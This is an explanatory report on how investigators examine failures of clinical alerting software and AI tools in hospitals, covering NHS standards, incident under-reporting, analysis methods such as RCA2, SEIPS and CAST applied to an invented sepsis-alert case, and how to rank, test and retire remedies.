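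Two national standards should cover such software whether or not it is a device. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy and use their products. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, and compliance is a legal duty. But NHS England receives no information about whether hospitals comply. Some of its staff thought enforcement was the job of the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects healthcare providers, but the CQC told HSSIB that it did not enforce the standards. It could ask whether a hospital had a safety case, but was unlikely to assess one because it lacked the technical skills.

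Manufacturers on the NHS purchasing list declare their own compliance and nobody verifies their answers, so hospitals cannot rely on a listing as evidence of compliance. Some hospitals received a hazard log with the original software but only a note of the changes when the manufacturer upgraded it. Several manufacturers said their responsibility for safety ended once a hospital had configured the product, even though they had designed it to be configured. In civil aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer must approve changes to safety-critical software.

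An investigator should therefore ask for both hazard logs and compare their dates with the configuration history. If a hospital changed an alert in March and neither log has an entry after January, it is possible that nobody assessed the change.

The current standards notices expire after July 2027. New ones will bind manufacturers as well as hospitals and may carry penalties. HSSIB could not establish how anyone would monitor compliance. It recommended that the CQC include DCB0160 in its assessments and that the MHRA clarify when prescribing software counts as a medical device.

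### Why incident databases undercount

When HSSIB searched LFPSE, it found 127 reports that specifically attributed an incident to electronic prescribing. Many had blank answers to the questions used to classify incidents, and in some it was unclear what had happened. People writing reports may not realise that software played a part, and may fear blame or expect nothing to change.

In one of HSSIB's earlier cases, a hospital paused an elderly man's anticoagulant because of a nosebleed, and nobody restarted it after a later procedure. Two days after the procedure he had a stroke, and he died. The prescribing software had no prompt to review a paused anticoagulant. Nothing had malfunctioned, so staff could easily have reported the incident as a forgotten drug and overlooked the software.

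Even a clear report can take years to reach other hospitals. In 2019, a hospital pharmacist reported that staff were recording penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug that appears near penicillin in alphabetical lists. The software then had no record of the penicillin allergy, so it could not warn about it. A national alert followed in 2025, after life-threatening reactions and at least one death.

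Similar problems appear in the FDA's database. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 safety events reported between 2015 and October 2021 that involved devices using machine learning. Sixteen per cent of the events involved harm, and 66% were hazards that could have caused it. Problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of events. Only 7% arose from the way people used a device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm.

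These percentages describe reported events, and a failure that leaves an error message or a poor image is much easier to report than one in which no alert fired. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* and judged that AI might have contributed to 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell, so the true share of these reports could be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

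In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined a larger group of AI devices, authorised between 2010 and 2023. They found that a handful of products accounted for most of the reports, and concluded that the existing system could not properly assess the devices' safety. A product with no reports may be safe, little used, or used by people who cannot tell when it fails, and the database does not record how many patients each product assessed.

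Recalls are another measure, but they also depend on someone finding the fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of 950 authorised devices were involved in 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation.

Investigators can use databases of reported failures to find similar ones, but not to calculate how often a system misses patients, because many failures can go unreported. Suppose software fails to warn about 1,000 patients who then suffer serious harm. Staff suspect the software in 100 cases, 40 of those involve a regulated device, and hospitals report 20 of the 40. The database would contain only 2% of the cases. If better training led staff to suspect the software in 200 cases, the number of reports would double even though the software was no more dangerous.

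### Proposals and new reporting channels

In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that respondents described under-reporting and inconsistent reports. The law firm Browne Jacobson noted in *AI in healthcare* that many clinicians did not know Yellow Card already covers AI devices.

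The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. They include staged authorisation, in which a new model first runs under close supervision, and continuous monitoring after that (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). They would also let the public search for safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents. An investigator could then check more easily whether other hospitals had reported the same fault.

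HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and could be fined for breaking the law. The Commission also wants a better Yellow Card scheme and a clearer definition of a medical device. It was concerned that many AI products reach the market as Class I devices on the manufacturer's own declaration. Class I is the lowest-risk category in the UK, whereas a Class I recall in the US is the most serious kind.

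The government has accepted the recommendations, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (6 October 2026). Acceptance does not itself create a reporting duty, so investigators still have to use the existing routes. The Commission's plans would also do little about missed alerts in software that remained outside the definition of a device, unless the NHS enforced its own safety standards.

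HSSIB has begun to investigate AI note-taking tools, which listen to consultations and draft the clinical record. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says the investigation will examine how these tools may harm patients and who is accountable for their safety. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027, but it has already seen signs that processes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are immature.

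These tools do not usually produce alerts, but they can affect the information alerts depend on. If a patient mentions chest pain and the draft note leaves it out, a rule that searches the notes for chest pain will not find it. HTN reports that the MHRA does not regulate some note-taking tools as medical devices, including those intended only to transcribe or summarise conversations for a clinician to review. An omission by an unregulated product could therefore prevent an alert in a different product.

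In the United States, ECRI's Problem Reporting Network now accepts reports of AI errors (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, August 2026). Hospitals and clinicians can report in confidence, including when they caught the error before it reached a patient. ECRI's experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a safety risk. The network accepts reports whether or not the software is legally a medical device, which makes it useful for many missed alerts.

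The reports will still come mostly from people who suspect something went wrong. In ECRI's survey, 31% of respondents had in the past year seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The 35% who were unsure have nothing to report. ECRI is also a private organisation and cannot force a vendor to hand over its logs.

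### Protected testimony and public inquests

Outside investigations differ in how much of what witnesses say becomes public. The Health and Care Act 2022 generally prohibits HSSIB from disclosing material it gathers for an investigation, except what it needs to include in its reports and in a few other cases, such as when the High Court orders disclosure. In the United States, a 2005 law gives similar protection to analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations. At an inquest, by contrast, witnesses normally give evidence in public, the family can question them, and the coroner's report and the replies to it usually appear online.

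The case for protection is that some facts exist only in people's memories. At Massachusetts General, nobody established who had turned off the crisis alarm. A nurse who feared dismissal or a lawsuit would have had good reason to stay silent, but the hospital needed to know whether staff routinely switched alarms off. Protection could also encourage an engineer to admit to editing the wrong rule, which might be the only explanation for a puzzling change. People may speak more freely with protection, but some could still stay silent because colleagues and managers might guess who spoke.

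Inquests are useful because outsiders can test the explanation. After the death of Theo Tuikubulau, the published correspondence showed how NHS England's explanation changed when the coroner questioned it. If the correspondence had been confidential, his family and other ambulance services could not have compared the answers. Public replies also let a later investigator discover that an organisation had known about a weakness for years.

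Each method has limits that matter for software. An inquest examines particular deaths, so it may miss a fault that mostly injured people who survived. The coroner also may not hear from everyone with relevant evidence, as the ambulance service complained in Oscar Keenan's case. HSSIB can study the same problem across many hospitals and publishes its findings, but readers cannot check them against the interviews. A report to a patient safety organisation may never become public, so a family could learn nothing from it.

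The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because protection matters most for what people say, and much of the evidence about software is in records. The American law does not protect original patient or provider records, and a hospital cannot avoid a required FDA report by first sending the information to a patient safety organisation. Hospitals should keep alert logs, rule versions and configuration history in their ordinary files, separate from confidential interviews. They can then show a coroner, a regulator or the family what the software did without revealing what a nurse said in confidence.

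## Analysing causes, choosing remedies and testing them

Investigators can use logs and interviews to establish what happened to a patient. To protect future patients, they also have to explain why it happened, choose a remedy and check that it works. Their explanation depends partly on their method, because different methods lead them to focus on different evidence.

### A sepsis alert that lost its lactate results

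In this invented case, a hospital's sepsis model alerts staff when a patient's score reaches 60. Lactate is one of its inputs, and the model uses a normal value when a patient has no lactate result. On 2 March the main laboratory installs a new analyser, which files lactate under a new code. The model's data feed still collects only results under the old code, so the model uses a normal lactate value for every ward patient. The emergency department's own analyser still uses the old code.

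Ward alerts fall from 30 a week to 12, while the emergency department still produces about 90. Nobody counts the wards separately, and the hospital's total falls from 120 to 102, which could be mistaken for normal variation.

On 14 April a surgical patient's lactate comes back at a dangerous 4.6 millimoles per litre. The patient's score is 48, but would have been 71 with the real result. The laboratory files the result at 22:10, but the night doctor, who is covering three wards, doesn't open it until 03:30. The patient dies the next day. Until the previous year, laboratory staff telephoned the ward about any lactate above 4, but the hospital ended these calls when it introduced the alert.

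### Root cause analysis and action

Hospitals began using root cause analysis in the 1990s, without a standard procedure. An expert panel later set one out in the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*. The name, pronounced "RCA squared", stands for root cause analysis and action. The panel disliked the old term because it implies that each event has one cause and that the work ends with the analysis. The procedure has six main steps:

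1. Within 72 hours of the event, one person scores it for severity and likelihood to decide whether it needs a full review.
2. A team of four to six people, none of them involved in the event, builds a timeline, visits the scene and interviews staff and family. The team compares what happened with what should have happened.
3. The team writes statements that link each cause to its effect, with evidence.
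4. It proposes remedies, including at least one that does not rely mainly on people's memory. Steps 2 to 4 should take no more than 30 to 45 days.
5. The chief executive or another senior manager approves or rejects each remedy. If they reject one, they give the team a reason so that it can propose another.
6. A named person carries out each remedy, and a named person measures whether it worked.

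The panel reproduces a matrix from the Department of Veterans Affairs that gives the highest score to any event that could kill, however unlikely, and scores a near miss as the worst outcome that could reasonably have followed. A silent fault can therefore qualify for a full review before it harms anyone, as the missing lactate results would have if an analyst had discovered them in March.

In the invented case, the team traces the failure back from the low score to the data feed. It learns that the laboratory announced the new code in an email to the analyst responsible for the alert, who had left in January. Its causal statement might read: "Notices of code changes went to one analyst's mailbox, which nobody read after she left, so nobody added the new code to the data feed." This statement identifies a specific fault that the hospital can repair. RCA2 suits a serious event whose steps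 can be traced, especially when one hospital controls most of them.

The Foundation's rules for causal statements discourage vague words such as "poor" or "inadequate", which can make an analysis look finished too early. ThinkReliability's *CDSS Change Impacts Patient Safety* (2016), a training example from a company that teaches root cause analysis, traces the Boston amiodarone fault from the missed thyroid tests back to the changed drug code, then to the rule that nobody updated, and finally to "Ineffective CDSS change management" (CDSS stands for clinical decision support system). The recommended long-term solution, a "robust change management program", restates that cause in positive terms, so an engineer at the hospital would still not know who should have told whom about the code.

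### The work system

The NHS contract now requires England's hospitals to use the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF). The framework lets them choose between several ways of learning from an incident and encourages them to use the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model. NHS England's *SEIPS quick reference guide and work system explorer* (2022) divides a work system into six elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, the physical surroundings, the organisation, and outside influences such as regulation. Together, these elements shape how staff work, which affects what happens to patients.

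Investigators first describe how staff normally do the work, which may differ from the written procedure. They then list the factors that helped or hindered under each element of the work system, and look for combinations of factors. The *Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) worksheet* from New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission has users mark each factor with plus or minus signs, with more signs for a stronger effect, and record how it interacts with other factors.

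Applying SEIPS to the invented case draws attention to the ward at night. The doctor was covering three wards (organisation), had to open each patient's results separately (task), and used a list that showed new results in order of arrival without marking dangerous ones (technology). These conditions had existed for years without a similar death, because the laboratory telephoned when a lactate was high. Once the calls ended, only the alert could bring an urgent result to a doctor who was busy elsewhere. A team that traced the code change back to an unread mailbox could easily miss this dependence on one alert, and repairing the data feed would not reduce it.

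SEIPS is most useful when the danger comes from ordinary working conditions, or when several incidents look different but happen in the same setting. It is less useful for analysing the software itself. A team of nurses and managers could fill in all six elements and write only "alert did not fire" under technology.

### The controls that should have prevented the loss

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), which comes from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025), anyone controlling a system needs a goal, the power to act, an accurate understanding of how the system works, and feedback about its present state. If one of these is missing, an accident can happen even when no part is broken.

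An investigator first identifies the hazard and the safety requirement that someone should have enforced. The investigator then draws a diagram of the people and organisations responsible for control at each level, with downward arrows for their instructions and upward arrows for the feedback they receive, as *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation* describes for a road crash. For each person or organisation, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the investigator then records their safety responsibilities, any unsafe action, the circumstances that explain it, and any mistaken belief behind it.

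In the invented case, someone able to treat the patient must learn promptly of a dangerous lactate level. The table applies the method to three of those responsible.

| Who | Responsibility | Mistaken belief | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Deliver correct results | Changing a code affects only the laboratory | Which alerts use each code |
| Hospital's sepsis committee | Make sure staff learn of dangerous results | The vendor checks that alerts are working | Number of alerts on each ward |
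| Vendor | Keep the model running | The hospital checks the data it sends | Share of patients with no lactate result |

The analyser measured lactate accurately, the data feed collected the code it was set to collect, and the model ran every time. The fault was in how they worked together, which nobody was responsible for checking. Investigators using CAST also examine the committee's decision the previous year to end the telephone calls. That decision was safe only as long as the model received every lactate result, and nobody wrote this condition down. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* reports that accidents often happen because a later change violates an assumption in the original analysis, making a safe design unsafe. If the committee had recorded its assumption, the laboratory could have found it before changing the code.

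CAST suits failures that involve more than one organisation, such as a dispute between a hospital and its vendor, and failures in which every part worked as designed. It takes more time and training than a timeline does, and it requires evidence from managers and suppliers, who may refuse to give it.

### Auditing the model

The three methods above explain an event. *The medical algorithmic audit*, which Liu, Glocker and colleagues published in 2022, describes how to look for a model's weaknesses more generally, including ones that have not yet harmed anyone. The auditors define the clinical task and the model's intended use. They map the parts of the system, from the input data to the clinician's response, and list how each could fail and with what consequences. They collect documents, data and the model itself, and then test it in three ways:

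- In exploratory error analysis, they read through the model's mistakes for something the patients have in common.
- In subgroup testing, they compare its performance between groups of patients.
- In adversarial testing, they deliberately change the inputs to see what makes it fail.

After an audit, the auditors decide how to reduce the risks they found and when to repeat the audit. Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share this work, because the developer understands the model and the hospital sees the patients.

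Suppose the auditors take 200 past ward patients with sepsis and remove their lactate results. The model's sensitivity falls from 70% to 40%. They then find that a quarter of the hospital's sepsis patients never had a lactate test before they deteriorated, and that the model had always filled in a normal value for them. Adding the new code to the data feed would not help these patients. A team that studied only the patient who died would have no reason to look for this problem, because that patient did have a test.

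This kind of audit is most useful for statistical models, particularly when many hospitals use the same one. It needs access that vendors may not give, and it does little to explain why nobody acted on a result that was in the record for more than five hours.

Investigators need a further kind of evidence when a language model fails. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method for AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It sorts possible causes into the system's design and training, the context in which it was working, and errors in how it understood or reasoned about the task. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. If a health chatbot missed an emergency, they would examine the model's training, the patient's messages and the documents the model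 retrieved, and whether it received the danger sign but misjudged it. The method was not written for hospitals, and the developer may be the only one with the records it requires.

Few hospitals could apply all four methods to one death, and the methods overlap. For example, SEIPS can guide the interviews in a root cause analysis, and a thorough RCA2 team might have asked about the telephone calls. A sensible approach is to build the timeline first, then choose a second method based on what the timeline leaves unexplained.

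### Why so many analyses end in training

Critics of root cause analysis have evidence that hospitals often do it badly. *It's time to step it up*, which calls for healthcare investigators to draw more on safety science, cites a review of 302 analyses by Kellogg and colleagues, who found that most of the solutions were training, process changes or reinforcement of existing policy. The paper also describes teams that settle on the first cause they find, such as a nurse who did not follow a procedure, and teams that rely on interviews and meetings without studying the workplace. Wong and Pawlicki cite reviews in which analyses commonly stopped at human error. They use the term "root cause seduction" for the appeal of a single explanation.

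Follow-up is another weakness. The National Patient Safety Foundation acknowledges that the same or similar events have recurred at hospitals that had completed an analysis. It warns that the analysis "may be pointless" if nobody carries out the remedies or measures their effect.

Defenders can reply that these faults lie in how people carry out the analysis. RCA2 requires several contributing factors, rejects human error as a root cause, and treats an analysis with no strong or intermediate remedy as a warning sign. Wong and Pawlicki agree that methods based on a chain of events can identify causes and improve safety, but they still object that the timeline itself draws attention to the people and events closest to the harm. In the invented case, the decision to end the telephone calls came months before the first entry on any timeline of the patient's care.

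England's experience suggests that a better method does not guarantee a better analysis. HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, published in October 2025, reports that staff welcomed the new framework, especially the move away from blaming individuals. Most knew the term SEIPS and mentioned it in their reports, but many applied the model superficially, sorting factors into separate categories without examining how they affected one another, which is the model's purpose. Staff seemed to make little use of the national kit's tools for planning an investigation, studying everyday work and combining evidence, but many used its tool for reviewing reports, which needs less training.

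Lack of time and practice explains much of this. By July 2025, 21,952 NHS staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 (30%) had completed it. For most people who attended HSSIB's support sessions, the course was their only training in these methods. Some hospitals had set up safety teams with dedicated investigators, while in others staff trained and investigated in their own time. Many still collected written statements because interviews took too long. HSSIB also found that investigations involving several organisations often covered only one part of the patient's care. This is a particular problem when different organisations are responsible for the alert, the laboratory and the ward.

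This evidence is second-hand, because HSSIB interviewed only its own investigators and teachers about what NHS staff had told them. The people who attend its courses may not be typical, and HSSIB teaches the kind of course it wants more staff to take. Still, its account is specific, and it had seen the superficial SEIPS diagrams in hospitals' own reports. Staff had asked to see how the tools apply in practice, so HSSIB published three worked examples on sepsis in June 2025. In July 2026, it added the second of three examples on mental health care (HSSIB, 2026).

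Readers judging an inquiry should therefore give little weight to its stated method. They will learn more by checking whether the findings explain why each person's actions made sense to them at the time, and whether the proposed remedies would change the conditions that made those actions seem sensible.

### Ranking the remedies

The National Patient Safety Foundation ranks remedies by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The Department of Veterans Affairs developed the ranking in 2001 from one used in industrial safety, which puts removing a hazard above protecting people from it. The examples below apply the Foundation's ranking to the lost lactate results.

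| Strength | Types of remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | Email laboratory staff a reminder to check alerts before changing a code |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software changes, more staff, fewer distractions | Show laboratory staff a list of the alerts that use a code before they change it |
| Stronger | Forcing functions, standard equipment, simpler processes | Block a new code until a simulated patient with a high lactate triggers the alert |

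A forcing function makes the wrong action impossible, or blocks the next step until someone has done the right one. Massachusetts General used one when it disabled the off switch for its crisis alarms. Removing the hazard is even better when practical. If every analyser in the hospital recorded lactate under one permanent code, replacing a machine would no longer risk breaking the alert.

The Foundation lists computer alerts for drug interactions as an intermediate remedy and audible alarms as a weaker one, since neither works unless someone responds. Investigators who recommend another alert after one was missed are therefore choosing a remedy with the same weakness. After the Septra overdose, for example, a third pop-up would have been a weaker remedy than an order screen that accepted only whole tablets.

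A second alert can also fail together with the first. If the hospital had added a simple rule that used the same data feed to warn about any lactate above 4, the code change would have silenced both alerts. Wong and Pawlicki call this a common-cause failure. They also warn that a backup can hide the loss of the main safeguard, because nobody notices the fault while the backup works. A telephone call from the laboratory would be a better backup because it doesn't depend on the feed, provided staff recorded each call that arrived without an alert.

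The ranking describes how a remedy works, not whether it addresses the right cause. Blocking untested codes would not have helped the patients who never had a lactate test. Strong remedies can also do harm. If the block delayed an urgent repair to an analyser, doctors might get no results at all. Someone therefore needs the authority to lift the block, with an automatic record of each use and a deadline for testing the code. Weak remedies can be useful too. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* describes training and policy changes as often necessary but unlikely to be enough by themselves.

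Under NHS England's *Safety action development guide* (2022), a team first describes the condition it wants to improve, without proposing a solution, so that it doesn't default to a familiar remedy. The team might write "laboratory staff cannot tell which alerts depend on a code", but not "we need a better change form", which is already a solution. It then compares several possible actions on six criteria: their effect on inequality, feasibility, acceptability to staff, cost and benefit, effectiveness, and whether they will last.

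### Proving that a repair works

The quickest check after a repair is to send a simulated patient's data through the system and see whether the alert appears. The test has to start where the real data start, so each analyser should send a simulated result under its current code, and the test should end at the device that a nurse or doctor carries. In the invented case, if an engineer typed a lactate of 4.6 directly into the sepsis model, the alert would appear and the test would pass, even though no ward patient's result could reach the model.

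Hospitals should repeat the tests after every change to the rule, the record software, the laboratory codes or the list of recipients. They should test other alerts as well as the one they meant to change, since the Boston lead-test alert may have broken during an edit intended for another rule. The test patients should differ in ward, analyser, unit of measurement and missing data, because running an identical patient through a fixed rule again adds nothing. They should include patients just above and just below the threshold, and some who should not trigger an alert.

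Two national schemes use simulated patients to test prescribing software. In the United States, the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit organisation that rates hospitals, runs a test in which hospitals enter medication orders for invented patients and record which dangerous orders produce a warning. American tests have found detection rates as low as 61% for potentially harmful orders, and a rate of 87% for potentially fatal ones. England's equivalent is the ePrescribing Risk and Safety Evaluation (ePRaSE), in which HSSIB has urged manufacturers and NHS organisations to take part.

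These tests can reveal a missing warning before any patient is at risk, and they compare hospitals on the same cases. But they cover only prescribing, so a good result doesn't show whether a sepsis alert works. They also measure whether a warning appears, but a doctor on a real ward might dismiss it. A hospital could improve its score by switching on every available warning, which is a reason for the tests to include harmless orders and count false alerts.

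#### Silent running

A simulated patient can show that an alert is able to fire. To learn how a new version behaves with real patients, a hospital can run it silently, so that it receives live data and records its alerts but does not show them to staff. Before the code change in the invented case, the model produced 30 ward alerts a week. Over four silent weeks, a repaired version should produce about 120, compared with 48 from the faulty one. A count of 60 would suggest that some results were still missing, and 400 would suggest a new fault.

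The repaired version could produce 120 alerts for the wrong patients, so clinicians should also read the records of a sample of patients with alerts. They should then find the patients who developed sepsis and check how many the model flagged in time. They need a rule for what to do if a hidden alert identifies someone in immediate danger. The hospital must keep its existing safeguards throughout the test, because the staff treating patients don't see the hidden alerts.

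Silent running suits a new model, a new threshold or a major update, but the hospital should not delay a simple repair for it. Without the correct lactate code, the wards lose about 18 alerts a week, so the hospital should add the code, test it with simulated patients the same day and watch the live results closely.

#### An owner and a date

Each remedy needs one person with the authority and resources to carry it out. The National Patient Safety Foundation advises against giving the job to a committee, because shared responsibility makes it less likely that anyone will do it. Relying on one person is also risky, as in the invented case, where the alert's only owner left. The hospital should therefore name a deputy and make handing over alerts part of leaving the job.

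The American Society for Health Care Risk Management's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025) recommends a meeting within 60 days of the team's last one to check progress, and audits to confirm that the change has lasted for 12 to 18 months. NHS England's guide distinguishes three things to measure. For the block on new laboratory codes, these are whether the hospital has installed it, whether staff use it as intended, and whether alerts now keep working when codes change, though hospitals often measure only the first.

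Waiting to see whether the fault returns is a poor test of the third remedy. At the Oregon study's rate of about 1.2 malfunctions a year, a hospital whose remedy had no effect would still have a 30% chance of finding no malfunctions in 12 months (e^−1.2) and a 17% chance in 18 months. NHS England also advises against judging a remedy by the number of reported incidents. A drill is faster and more convincing: someone submits a harmless code change that would break an alert on the test system and sees whether the block stops it.

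### Switching a system off

Sometimes the right remedy is to stop using the system. A hospital has good reason to do so if the alerts mostly come after clinicians have already acted, if low scores lead staff to delay care, or if the vendor cannot explain or correct a dangerous fault. Even a system that finds some patients may take more staff time than it is worth. Suppose a sepsis alert identifies 10 patients a year whom nobody suspected of having sepsis, and produces 5,000 false alerts that take three minutes each. Staff spend 250 hours a year on the false alerts, or about 40 minutes a day. If a nurse could use those 40 minutes to review abnormal results and find 15 such patients a year, patients would be safer without the alert, but only if the hospital gave a nurse that time.

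NHS England's guide recommends deciding in advance when to abandon a remedy, so that people who have invested in it are not tempted to continue no matter what. The same practice would suit alerts. For example, before launch, a hospital could commit to switching off a model that flags fewer than half of sepsis patients before treatment starts, unless a repair brings it above that level within three months. Senior managers should make the final decision because, as the National Patient Safety Foundation argues, only an organisation's top leadership can accept a risk on its behalf.

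When a hospital switches off an alert, another safeguard must replace it the same day. The hospital first needs to find out which checks it dropped when it introduced the alert. In the invented case, switching off the model without restoring the laboratory's telephone calls would leave patients less protected than before the hospital bought it. Staff on every shift need to know that the alert is off, because anyone who doesn't will assume that a patient with no alert is safe. If the system is a patient-facing chatbot, its replacement, such as the number of a staffed telephone line, must appear in the same place.

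The hospital should also keep counting patients who deteriorate without a warning. The published accounts of Michigan's switch-off in 2020 do not include this count. A hospital can find out whether the replacement is working by reviewing the same number of sepsis cases each month before and after it switches off the alert, and recording how long each patient waited for treatment. If the replacement is not working, the hospital can restore the alert.
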